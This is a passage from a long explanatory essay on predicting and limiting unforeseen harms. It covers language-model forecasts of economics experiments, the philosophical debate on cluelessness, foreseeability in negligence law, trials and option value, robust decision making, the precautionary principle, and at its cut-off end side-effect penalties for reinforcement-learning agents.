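| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

Astra's error was 47 percent lower than the error from always predicting zero. Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments, since a study of a few hundred people can only estimate an effect approximately. For the 19 papers where Vivalt could subtract this part, the reduction was 62 percent. Astra's average miss was 0.098 SD, nearly twice the median, because some of its predictions were far off. A few papers accounted for much of the total squared error.

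Most of the models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was only 65 percent. Predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a council could use the ranges to decide which effects to study further.

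She also compared the models' forecasts with forecasts made by averaging earlier studies of the same intervention. Averaging gave a median error of 0.093 SD in an older collection of 635 studies. This comparison favors the models because effects in the older studies were larger. After she adjusted for that, the models were still more accurate in the newest sample, but the difference could be due to chance. An AI forecast may therefore be about as useful as a set of similar past studies, which would make it valuable when no such studies exist.

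Vivalt found few results in which the intervention made things worse, and few forecasts that it would, which is the main weakness of this test as a measure of how well people predict harm. Economists mostly run experiments on interventions they hope will help. A forecaster who ignored side effects could therefore do quite well by predicting a small benefit every time.

A published result can also leave out spillovers, as an ordinary trial of help for jobseekers would. A forecast that exactly matches such a result will be wrong in the same way.

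### Effects that nobody asked about

In all of these tests, someone other than the forecasters chose the questions. A language model drafted Vivalt's questions, but it drew them from plans in which the economists had listed the outcomes they would measure. The scores therefore show how well forecasters answer questions about effects, but not whether they would have thought to ask them.

A direct test of predicting side effects would take actions whose harms are now known, describe each action as it appeared beforehand, and ask for a list of possible harms. It would score both recall, the share of the real harms that appear on the list, and precision, the share of the listed harms that turned out to be real. If a road caused eight harms and a forecaster named six of them in a list of 50, her recall would be 75 percent and her precision 12 percent. Precision is needed because a forecaster could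 raise her recall just by listing more harms.

Testing a language model this way is difficult because its training data usually describes the harm. Any recent model's training data, for example, covers the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. Vivalt solved this problem for economics by using results only a few months old. But harms can take years to appear, as they did with many approved drugs, and by the time a tester could score a model's predictions, the model would be out of date. The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, which requires removing every trace of later information.

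It is also hard to know how many harms there were to find. One way to estimate this comes from ecology, where researchers count fish by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real harms from a set of past road schemes, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's harms. If she also found half of all the harms, there were

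$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

The reviewers found 25 effects between them, so an estimated five are missing. This estimate assumes that the reviewers think independently. If they trained at the same university and have the same blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Using two copies of the same language model would make the estimate even less accurate.

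The drug safety records described earlier offer some indirect evidence of how well people predict side effects. Most of the new boxed warnings concerned a risk already on the label, but only a third of the confirmed risks in the Japanese study had first appeared in the plans as potential risks. These shares resemble recall, but companies update labels and plans after approval, and may have added some of the risks only after patients began to report problems. Neither study shows how many listed risks never materialised, so we can't calculate precision from them.

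The car wash questions give a reason to doubt that skill at answering questions carries over to naming harms. There, models often knew the decisive fact when somebody asked about it, but failed to bring it up themselves. A council using an AI system would then need to supply the right question first, and the system's accuracy would apply only to the harms that somebody had named. If the council and the system together name 75 percent of the serious harms, and correctly recognise 80 percent of those as likely enough to act on, they will catch

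$$0.75 \times 0.8 = 60\%$$

of them. A perfect forecaster of named effects would raise this to 75 percent, and no further improvement in forecasting those effects would help with the rest.

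## Do unforeseeable effects undermine choice or blame?

Researchers can score forecasts of effects that appear within a few years, but an action keeps having effects long after that. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that these later effects are so large, and so completely hidden from us, that nobody could tell right from wrong if the difference depended on all of them.

### A bandit shows mercy

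Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard, who destroys a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, Richard spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so Richard's mercy led to the harm Hitler did to millions of people.

Almost anyone could take Angie's place in this story. Shiller (2020) points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that Hitler's family tree has around $2^{100}$ places for people of Angie's generation. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must fill many of the places. Most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were probably ancestors of Hitler.

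Much smaller acts also change who exists. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) follows the effects of stopping to help an old lady across the road. Both people get home a little later, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and that delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who lives a different life and has different children. The town's new road changes thousands of journeys a day, so within a year or two it will have changed the identity of many of the babies born nearby.

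Lenman's target was consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his argument roughly like this:

1. A great many acts change who is born, and those changes go on spreading.
2. The effects that anyone can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean of the actual effects.
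3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.

The argument applies to Hitler's own acts too. The Holocaust greatly changed who was born afterwards, so a consequentialist couldn't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But everybody can tell that it was wrong, so consequentialism must be false.

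Other moral theories also face part of the problem. Greaves notes that any plausible theory gives some weight to consequences, even if it also gives weight to rights or promises.

### Why the unknown effects don't fade or cancel out

Greaves thinks it is implausible that an act's effects shrink with time. The number of people who owe their existence to the old lady's crossing will tend to grow from one generation to the next, and each of them can do as much good or harm as anyone else. The philosopher G. E. Moore had suggested in 1903 that effects do shrink, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond.

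It is also tempting to think that the good and bad effects will cancel out. They do cancel to some extent, but rarely well enough. Suppose an act has a million unknown effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. The average net effect is zero, but the average *size* of the net effect, ignoring its direction, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{\pi}} \approx 800.$$

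The old lady's safe crossing, if it is worth one unit, is very unlikely to tip the balance.

### Two sealed envelopes

Most consequentialists reply that people should choose the act with the highest expected value, and needn't know which act will turn out best. Let $U$ be the total of the unknown effects, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000, as in the example of a million effects. If the foreseeable gain is 1, the chance that the act makes the world better overall is

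$$P(1 + U > 0) \approx 50.04\%,$$

which is hardly better than a coin toss. But the expected gain is

$$1 + 0 = 1,$$

exactly what it would be if there were no unknown effects.

Lenman doubted that such a tiny advantage could be much of a reason for doing anything. But suppose you have to choose between two sealed envelopes that look the same, each containing an unknown amount of money, possibly thousands of pounds, and somebody has taped a £1 coin to the outside of one. You should obviously take the one with the coin. The coin makes that envelope only slightly more likely to be the better one, but it is still worth a pound. The MIT notes similarly argue that saving a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

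Lenman also objected that it is odd to assign zero both when you know an act makes no further difference and when you have no idea whether it will be a blessing or a catastrophe. The two situations differ mainly in how much it would be worth to find out more. If you know that $U$ is zero, you have nothing to learn. If $U$ has a standard deviation of 1,000, learning its true value before you choose would be worth about 398 units on average, because you could then avoid the act whenever it would do harm. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's article, argues that high stakes nobody can foresee don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

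### The colour of a book

The expected-value reply depends on $U$ having a mean of zero. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, under which you should give two possibilities the same credence if you have no more reason to believe one than the other. For example, if you know only that a coin has two sides, you should give heads a credence of ½.

This principle contradicts itself if you apply it without restriction. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. The principle seems to give red a credence of ½ if you list the possibilities as red and not red, but ⅕ if you list them as red, blue, green, yellow and any other colour. Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false, and Lenman used this against the expected-value reply.

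Greaves answers that the paradox rules out only the unrestricted principle. A narrower version may be true even if nobody knows how to state it. Doctors rely on something like this narrower version when they interpret a medical trial, because the usual statistical methods start from "flat" credences that favour no result in advance. Elinor Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical rationality would collapse without it.

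The old lady's case is also much more like the coin than the book. You can imagine a chain of events in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it's equally plausible that not helping her would lead to the same dictator, and nothing you know favours either story. It would be bizarre to leave her at the kerb because of the first one. In cases like this, the assumption of a zero mean seems sound.

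### When the reasons don't match

Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness, and thinks it is harmless. She contrasts it with *complex* cluelessness, which has three features:

- there is some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better;
- there is some reason to think the same of the other act;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

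Her main example is giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. In slides on the same subject, Greaves supposes that every $3,000 saves the life of a child under five. If the child lives another 60 healthy years, each year costs

$$\frac{3000}{60} = 50 \text{ dollars},$$

which is very cheap. But saving children also changes the size of the population. The children may grow up to have children of their own, and parents may have fewer babies when fewer of them die. Greaves also mentions the worry that governments will do less about healthcare if foreigners pay for it. She thinks that these indirect effects almost certainly add up to more than 60 years of healthy life, but nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

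The case for thinking that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case for thinking that it has too few, so the two cases are not symmetrical. Mixed evidence alone doesn't justify treating the two views as equally likely.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Purely simple cases are certainly hard to find. For example, someone who sees you help the old lady may be a little kinder that afternoon, which is a reason to expect good indirect effects rather than bad ones. Most acts probably have some effects that are symmetrical and some that aren't. We can leave the symmetrical ones out of the comparison, but we still need to estimate the others.

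The town's road is a mixed case. It will change who is born, but we can't see any tendency for that to make things better or worse. It may also help the town grow, which would pay for better schools, or it may keep the town dependent on cars for a century.

Suppose the road's direct gain is worth 1, and the council could reasonably put the mean indirect effect anywhere from −5 to +3. The expected total then runs from

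$$1 - 5 = -4 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1 + 3 = +4.$$

By some reasonable estimates the road is worth building, by others it isn't, and nothing the council knows settles which estimate to use.

This differs from a tie, in which a small bonus to one option would make it the better choice. If the road's direct gain rises from 1 to 2, the total ranges from −3 to +5, and the council still can't rank the options. The direct gain would have to exceed 5 before every reasonable estimate favoured the road.

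### Choosing with a range of credences

Philosophers describe the council's state of mind as an *imprecise credence*. The council has a set of probability functions that the evidence doesn't rule out, rather than a single probability for each outcome. One rule for choosing in this state, maximality, permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value according to every function in the set. Under this rule, the council may build the road or leave it unbuilt.

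Greaves considers this rule and two others. A stricter rule forbids an act if another act is better according to any function in the set, which would forbid both building the road and not building it. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether the council may build the road. She thinks the third rule best captures the discomfort people feel in such cases, because the council must choose even though it is indeterminate what it may do.

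*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) extends the problem to choices that look easy. If the indirect effects of saving lives are large enough and uncertain enough, some reasonable estimates will favour giving to Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children, over the Against Malaria Foundation. The maximality rule then permits either gift, though many people would say that someone who wants to do the most good should choose the Against Malaria Foundation. Mogensen concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that takes the distant future seriously without playing down how uncertain it is.

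Critics have pointed out that the same reasoning could imply that it is permissible to give to a charity that *spreads* malaria. Almost nobody will accept that, so the argument is probably flawed, but philosophers disagree about what the flaw is.

Some blame the imprecise credences. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue that rational credences must be precise. Suppose you could reasonably put the chance of rain tomorrow anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and somebody offers you two bets, one after the other:

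| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lose £10 | Win £15 |
| Second | Win £15 | Lose £10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of £5, whatever the weather. Yet each bet looks good on some of your estimates and bad on others, so the maximality rule lets you turn down the first and then the second. Someone with a precise credence would always accept at least one, because the first has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60 percent, and the second if it is above 40 percent. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that you should plan for both bets together, although that is harder when you don't know what choices are coming.

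Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues instead that these cases are distinctive because the agent's credences would change so easily. The council's best estimate of the road's total value might be +0.5, while it expects that another month of research could easily change that estimate to −3 or +4. On this view the council can rank its options, but it also has a strong reason to do the research first if it can. If no research would help, it can act on its best estimate.

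Others keep the imprecise credences and question the maximality rule. Suppose the road's expected total ran from −1 to +99. The rule would still give no ranking, because a few of the estimates are negative. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores whether such a set could support one act more than another even when its estimates disagree. That support is hard to measure. If the council measures it by the 99 percent of the range that is positive, it is treating every point in the range as equally likely, and so has returned to a precise credence.

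Greaves ends up unsure how serious the problem is. The same kind of problem arises when people choose a career or a government decides whether to raise taxes, and most people manage without despair. This suggests that having to make a somewhat arbitrary judgement isn't a disaster, though it doesn't prove that people have good reasons for what they choose.

### Other ways out

Joanna Burch-Brown argued that we can know something about the typical consequences of a *type* of action, even if we can't predict what a single act will lead to. The arithmetic supports her up to a point. If a million people each do an act with a foreseeable gain of 1, and the unknown effects are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000, the expected total is a million and its standard deviation is

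$$1{,}000 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Together, these acts have about an 84 percent chance of doing more good than harm, compared with 50.04 percent for one of them. But repetition doesn't help with complex cluelessness. If each act has a hidden average effect of −2, a million such acts leave the world worse by about a million units. To detect the harm, someone would have to observe the long-run effects, most of which haven't happened yet.

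The economist Tyler Cowen pointed to acts with very large foreseeable stakes. If the unknown effects have a standard deviation of 1,000 units, an act that foreseeably does 1,000 units of good has an 84 percent chance of being better overall. But acts with large stakes tend to have large unknown effects too. Preventing a war changes who is born across a continent, and if that raises the standard deviation to 100,000, the chance falls to 50.4 percent. Large stakes therefore help only if the unknown effects don't grow along with them.

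Shiller argues that if the world contains genuine chance, the effects of ordinary acts fade. He illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98 percent of the time and one that lands tails 98 percent of the time. You toss one. If it lands the way it usually does, you toss it again, and if it doesn't, you switch to the other coin. After ten tosses, there is still an 83 percent chance that the latest result matches the first coin's bias. After 100 tosses, the chance falls to 50.8 percent. Each toss can affect later results as much as the choice of the first coin could, so that choice soon has little effect on the results.

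History may work in the same way. Angie's survival was necessary for Hitler's birth, but a vast number of chance events separated the two. Had she died, some other genocidal dictator might have been about as likely to appear in the twentieth century. Shiller thinks of each act as leaving open a huge, effectively random sample of possible futures, and large random samples from the same population are much alike. So an act may change which people exist without noticeably changing the odds of war or prosperity.

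Shiller's argument depends on there being enough genuine chance, and physicists haven't settled whether there is. A small change in the odds can also matter if the stakes are enormous. Shiller treats a change of $10^{-20}$ in the probability of a genocide as negligible, but if an outcome involved $10^{22}$ lives, the same change would amount to 100 lives in expectation. He also exempts acts that clearly push events in a lasting direction, so his argument doesn't cover the road's effect on the town's growth.

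Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks Lenman's problem is worse than ignorance of an act's consequences. Suppose you help an old lady instead of going to the pub. Comparing the two acts by their actual consequences requires a fact about everything that would have happened if you had gone to the pub, and Hájek doubts there is one. If somebody had then tossed a coin, it might have landed heads or tails, and it isn't true that it *would* have landed heads.

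Determinism doesn't remove the difficulty, because "going to the pub" covers many slightly different acts. Perhaps arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain second would lead to a wonderful future, and arriving one millisecond later would lead to a terrible one. Even if God told you this, you couldn't time your arrival that precisely, a problem Hájek calls clumsiness.

Hájek's proposed repair is useful even if, as some philosophers believe, there are facts about exactly what would have happened. He would compare the *chances* of good and bad outcomes given each act. His example is a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to a fair coin. The 50 percent chance that billions of people will die is enough to make the act wrong, even though it isn't true that they would die if he did this, or that they would survive. The repair gives a council something definite to estimate, though the council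 may still have no idea how a road changes the chance of a good twenty-second century.

One can also accept our ignorance but deny that it counts against consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with radical scepticism. Most people still believe in an external world even though philosophers have trouble proving that we know anything about it. Similarly, if one of two identical buttons will flood a valley and you don't know which, the flood still matters. This reply defends consequentialism as an account of what matters but doesn't help you choose which button to press.

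### Effects that nobody has thought of

The council's range from −5 to +3 covers only indirect effects that somebody has considered. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises a series of posts about the effects that nobody has considered. DiGiovanni thinks these effects undermine impartial altruism, which means caring equally about everyone's welfare, however distant they are. He argues, roughly, that an impartial altruist needs a justification that accounts for all of an act's effects, including those they are unaware of, and that nobody has such a justification for preferring any act to any other.

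DiGiovanni objects to the reply that we can treat the unimagined good and bad effects as balancing out, as in the old lady's case, because not knowing their net direction doesn't make them precisely symmetrical. Discovering one new effect should change what you believe about the rest. Suppose the council learns that lorries carry the seeds of an invasive plant along new roads. It now has some reason to suspect other unlisted ecological harms, so the unlisted effects no longer look balanced.

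A reader commenting on *Cluelessness* welcomed this, reasoning that if new discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct the estimates and stop being clueless. The reader also thinks probabilities should be precise and so rejects the argument's starting point.

If someone expects her estimate to change in a particular direction, she should change it now. Someone who expects to learn tomorrow that the road is worse than she thinks should think worse of it today. But she can expect her estimate to move a lot without knowing which way, and this is compatible with a current estimate of zero. The disagreement is about whether she has good enough grounds for choosing zero over −1 or +2. She has some evidence for the seeds, but almost none for effects that nobody can name.

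Another response is to *bracket* the effects we are clueless about and act on the rest. The council would then build the road for its direct gain of 1. DiGiovanni doubts that this is an impartial justification, and adds that anyone who accepts it should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, an entry in a competition for critiques of his posts, starts from the same demand that impartial people account for every morally relevant effect, however distant.

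DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, and it wouldn't be a problem for a council that thinks its main duty is to the town's current residents. Lenman similarly thought that if people are concerned with consequences at all, they should be concerned with the visible ones.

### From choice to blame

People who reject consequentialism may have more trouble with unknown effects than consequentialists do. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill pointed out in 2021 that many moral theories treat causing harm as worse than failing to help. Suppose driving to the shops will, through its effects on who is born, cause 500 units of harm and 500 of benefit over the centuries. If harms that you cause count double, the drive scores

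$$500 - 2 \times 500 = -500,$$

and you should apparently stay at home forever.

It would help to deny that the driver causes those harms in the morally important sense. According to the MIT notes, in everyday speech we often treat a causal chain as broken when another person makes a free choice or a coincidence intervenes. Hitler chose to commit genocide, so we blame him and not Richard. This view doesn't suit consequentialists very well, according to the same notes, because the reason to feed starving people doesn't depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine. In another paper, Mason also finds it very odd to define rightness by consequences centuries away. The everyday view seems right at least for blame.

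Most people accept that you aren't to blame for a harm you couldn't have known about, but this seems to reward people who make sure they don't know. Bruno (2024) argues that such chosen ignorance is more widespread than it first appears. A factory manager might cancel a safety inspection because she suspects what it would reveal. If a cracked boiler then explodes, she can truthfully say that she had no way of knowing about the crack. She still seems blameworthy, because she could have known if she hadn't cancelled the inspection.

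### Oil in Sydney Harbour

Courts have had to turn these intuitions into a rule. The 1921 English case *Re Polemis* made careless people liable for all the direct results of their carelessness. Workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the company that had hired the ship still had to pay.

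The rule changed because of a fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951. The crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large amount of furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf about 180 metres away, where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries and concluded that it was safe to continue. More than two days after the spill, hot metal from the welding apparently set light to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

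The wharf's owners sued. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators weren't liable for the fire. It rejected the rule from *Re Polemis* and asked instead whether a reasonable person would have foreseen damage of that kind. The operators should have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fouling and fire are different kinds of damage.

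The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won in 1966 by showing that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small but real risk of fire. The wharf's owners had little reason to prove this in their earlier case, because if the fire was foreseeable, their own welders had been careless too, which at the time could have defeated their whole claim. The two rulings differed on whether the same fire was foreseeable because the parties chose to prove different things.

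The second *Wagon Mound* case also dealt with when somebody may ignore a small risk. In 1951 the House of Lords had excused a cricket club after a ball hit a woman in the road outside, because balls rarely left the ground and the chance of one hitting anybody was tiny. The oil was different, because stopping the spill would have been easy and nobody had a good reason to let it continue. Suppose the spill had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a fire that would do £5 million of damage. The expected loss is £500, so a reasonable engineer would close the valve if doing so cost £10.

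### The kind of harm and its details

The law doesn't require anyone to foresee exactly how a harm will happen. In 1958, workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The explosion was a surprise, but anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned by a paraffin lamp. The House of Lords held in 1963 that this was enough for the boy to win.

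People can be liable for harm even if they did not foresee how serious it would be. In a 1962 case, a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip, and the burn set off a cancer that killed him. His employer was liable for his death because a burn was foreseeable.

The kind of harm is a sensible middle level of detail for courts to require people to foresee, because precautions usually depend on it. Guarding the manhole, for example, would have protected the boy from a slow fire as well as from an explosion. If courts required people to foresee the details, they could hardly hold anybody liable, because every accident has some feature that nobody predicted, such as the exact minute of the explosion. But if foreseeing "some harm" were enough, nearly everyone would be liable for everything, since any act might hurt someone somehow.

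Deciding what counts as the same kind of accident is often difficult. In a case the Court of Appeal decided in 1964, a cover had slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but a minute or two later the cover reacted chemically and caused an eruption that burned a worker. He lost because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. The boy in Edinburgh had won, even though the explosion in his case was equally surprising. The worker would probably have won too if the court had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid".

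The test also covers effects that a reasonable person would have foreseen, even if the defendant didn't. It doesn't excuse a council that never thought about a blocked drain when any competent engineer would have. If the embankment slips, the council can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have known which night it would happen or whose car would be underneath.

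## How can harm be limited without full foresight?

An engineer can close a leaking valve without knowing where the oil would have drifted or what would have ignited it. Many precautions similarly limit harm that nobody has predicted in detail. They still require some foresight, and they fail in different ways without it.

### Trying it first

Suppose an action brings a gain of 10, but there is a 20 percent chance that it also causes a loss of 40 that nobody can undo. Acting now is worth

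$$10 - 0.2 \times 40 = 2,$$

so someone who must either act now or never act should go ahead. But suppose a trial costs 1 and always reveals the harm if there is one. She will then go ahead 80 percent of the time and drop the plan otherwise, which is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 - 1 = 7.$$

Most trials are less reliable. If the trial reveals the harm with probability $q$, there is a $0.2(1-q)$ chance that she goes ahead and ends up with $10 - 40 = -30$. Trying first is then worth

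$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2(1-q)(-30) - 1 = 1 + 6q.$$

A trial that reveals the harm half the time is worth 4. If its chance of revealing the harm is below one in six, the trial is worth less than acting at once, which is worth 2. False alarms also reduce the trial's value. If the perfect trial gave a false alarm for 30 percent of harmless actions, its value would fall from 7 to 4.6.

A trial can reveal a harm nobody had thought of. A council that closes the High Street to cars for a month may discover that ambulances get stuck in the side streets. But the council can't estimate $q$ for harms it hasn't imagined, so it can't calculate how much longer or larger the trial should be to catch them.

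### Keeping options open

Sometimes people can learn about a harm just by waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and its benefits were uncertain.

Suppose a council wants to build on a wetland, with the same gain and possible loss as before, and will learn in a year whether the harm is real. If it ignores that future information, it will value waiting at 2 at most, since it expects to face the same choice next year. If it takes the information into account, waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, before subtracting the cost of the delay. The difference of 6 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The council should wait if a year's delay costs less than 6,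 even though building now has a positive expected value. This holds even if the council is not risk-averse, because the calculation uses only averages.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If a council can learn how building affects the wetland only by building on it, then waiting postpones the benefits of building and teaches the council nothing, so it might do better to build on one corner first.

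Irreversibility doesn't always favour the cautious option, either. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when money goes into equipment with only one use. A town that builds a £5 million flood barrier can't get the money back if the floods never come, so it may have a reason to delay the barrier as well as a reason to delay building on the wetland.

### Harms that come late or only at full scale

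Suppose the harm is equally likely to appear at any time over the next ten years, and the trial costs 1 a year. Each extra year raises $q$ by 0.1, which is worth 0.6, so no trial is worth its cost. A trial also needs enough people to detect a rare harm, as the rule of three shows.

Other harms depend on scale. A handful of refrigerators would not have released enough CFCs to damage the ozone layer noticeably. A small trial can even make a harmful change look beneficial, as it would for the added road in Braess's paradox, which helps only when traffic is light.

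Expanding an activity in stages can limit harms that depend on scale, because people can stop when trouble appears. It works badly if they expand a lot before the harm becomes visible. If a product's sales double every year and its harm takes ten years to appear, annual sales will be 1,024 times their original level by the time the first year's sales cause visible damage.

Another approach is to make the action easier to undo. Suppose the council blocks the High Street with movable planters instead of digging up the road, which costs 3 more but cuts the possible loss from 40 to 5. The plan is then worth

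$$10 - 3 - 0.2 \times 5 = 6,$$

compared with 2 for the permanent version. But removing the planters won't bring back a newsagent who went bankrupt in the meantime. A temporary change can also be a poor guide to a permanent one, as with free parking on a few Saturdays.

### Choosing without a best forecast

A council that can't run a trial may have several models of what will happen and no good way to choose between them. *Robust decision making*, a method developed by Robert Lempert and others at the research organisation RAND, looks for actions that do acceptably well across many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with using models to describe a single best-estimate future. The method typically works like this:

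1. Analysts and the people affected list the possible actions, the uncertainties and what would count as an acceptable result.
2. A computer runs each action through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. The analysts look for the conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. They revise the actions to cope with those conditions, often by adding a rule for changing course later, and run the models again.

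For example, suppose the council has to choose a drain for an underpass. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage, in millions of pounds. *Regret* is how much more an option costs than the cheapest option in the same future.

| Drain | Rain stays as now | Wetter | Much wetter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| Large | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Small, with room to expand | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

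The expandable drain is the robust choice because it costs at most £2 million more than the cheapest option in any of the three futures, though it is never the cheapest itself. If the council's forecast of 80, 15 and 5 percent for the three futures is right, the small drain is cheaper on average, at £2.55 million instead of £3.1 million. But if the forecast is wrong and the probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent, the small drain costs £6 million on average and the expandable one £4.9 million.

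Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describe how seven American states used the method to plan for shortages on the Colorado River. The study, published by the federal Bureau of Reclamation in 2012, tested the existing rules for managing the river against more than 20,000 possible futures, with different river flows and demands for water up to 2060. One failure it tested for was Lake Mead, a huge reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. The danger was greatest in futures where the river carried less than 15 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres) a year on average and less than 13 million during its worst eight-year drought. The average over the previous century was roughly 15 million, so even a slightly drier future could put the reservoir at risk.

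The analysts then tested packages of measures, such as saving, reusing and desalinating water, which the states would introduce only when warning signs appeared. The packages made failures much less common, but none prevented them in every future. Cities and farms needed to save water in nearly all the futures, so the states could agree to start there without first agreeing on a climate forecast. Lake Mead had fallen to about 1,040 feet by 2022, which showed that the danger was real. The study's benefit is harder to judge, because nobody knows what the states would have done without it.

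A plan may succeed in 90 percent of the runs simply because the analysts included many mild futures, so that figure is not the probability that the plan will succeed. Running more futures also won't reveal a harm that is missing from all of the models, just as testing more guinea pigs wouldn't have revealed the danger to the ozone layer.

### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where people can explain how a harm could happen but can't quantify it. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration's wording leaves open which measures they should take.

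A more usable version is that people should take precautions in proportion to a serious or irreversible harm once there is a credible account of how an action could cause it, without waiting for proof that it will happen. CFCs met this test in 1974, when Molina and Rowland explained how chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The ban was fairly cheap because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps.

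The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in the early 2000s that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. If an action must be proved safe before anyone may take it, the same standard should apply to doing nothing, which can also cause serious harm. A ban on unproven refrigerants in 1930 would have left families with refrigerators containing toxic sulphur dioxide. Delaying a new drug protects people from its side effects, but others may die of the disease while they wait. Sunstein thought people see the principle as a clear guide only because they notice some risks, such as those of new technologies, and overlook others.

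Precautions can have side effects. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs as well.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the same test should apply to the precaution. If there is an equally credible account of how the precaution could cause comparable harm, the principle doesn't justify it. This avoids paralysis in cases like the spray cans, because nobody had a credible account of how pumps could cause a catastrophe. It helps less with choosing between nuclear power and coal, because there are credible accounts of serious harm from both.

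The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limits the principle to certain choices. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. The bad outcomes also have to be realistic. Without these limits, the rule would be far too cautious. In the trial example, the worst outcome is −30 for acting and 0 for not acting, so the rule would forbid acting even if the chance of the loss were one in a million and the expected gain were 9.99996. Sunstein himself came to accept a narrower principle for catastrophes.

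These replies make the principle more consistent, but it still applies only once someone has a credible account of the harm. Lowering the standard to "this might do harm in some way nobody has imagined" wouldn't help, because that is true of every option, including doing nothing.

### Penalising an AI agent for side effects

Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. If its designer rewards it only for carrying a box across a room quickly, the reward gives it no incentive to go around a vase in its path.

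Early proposals tried to avoid listing every vase by penalising the agent for changing the world. The agent would receive

$$\text{reward for the task} - \beta \times d,$$

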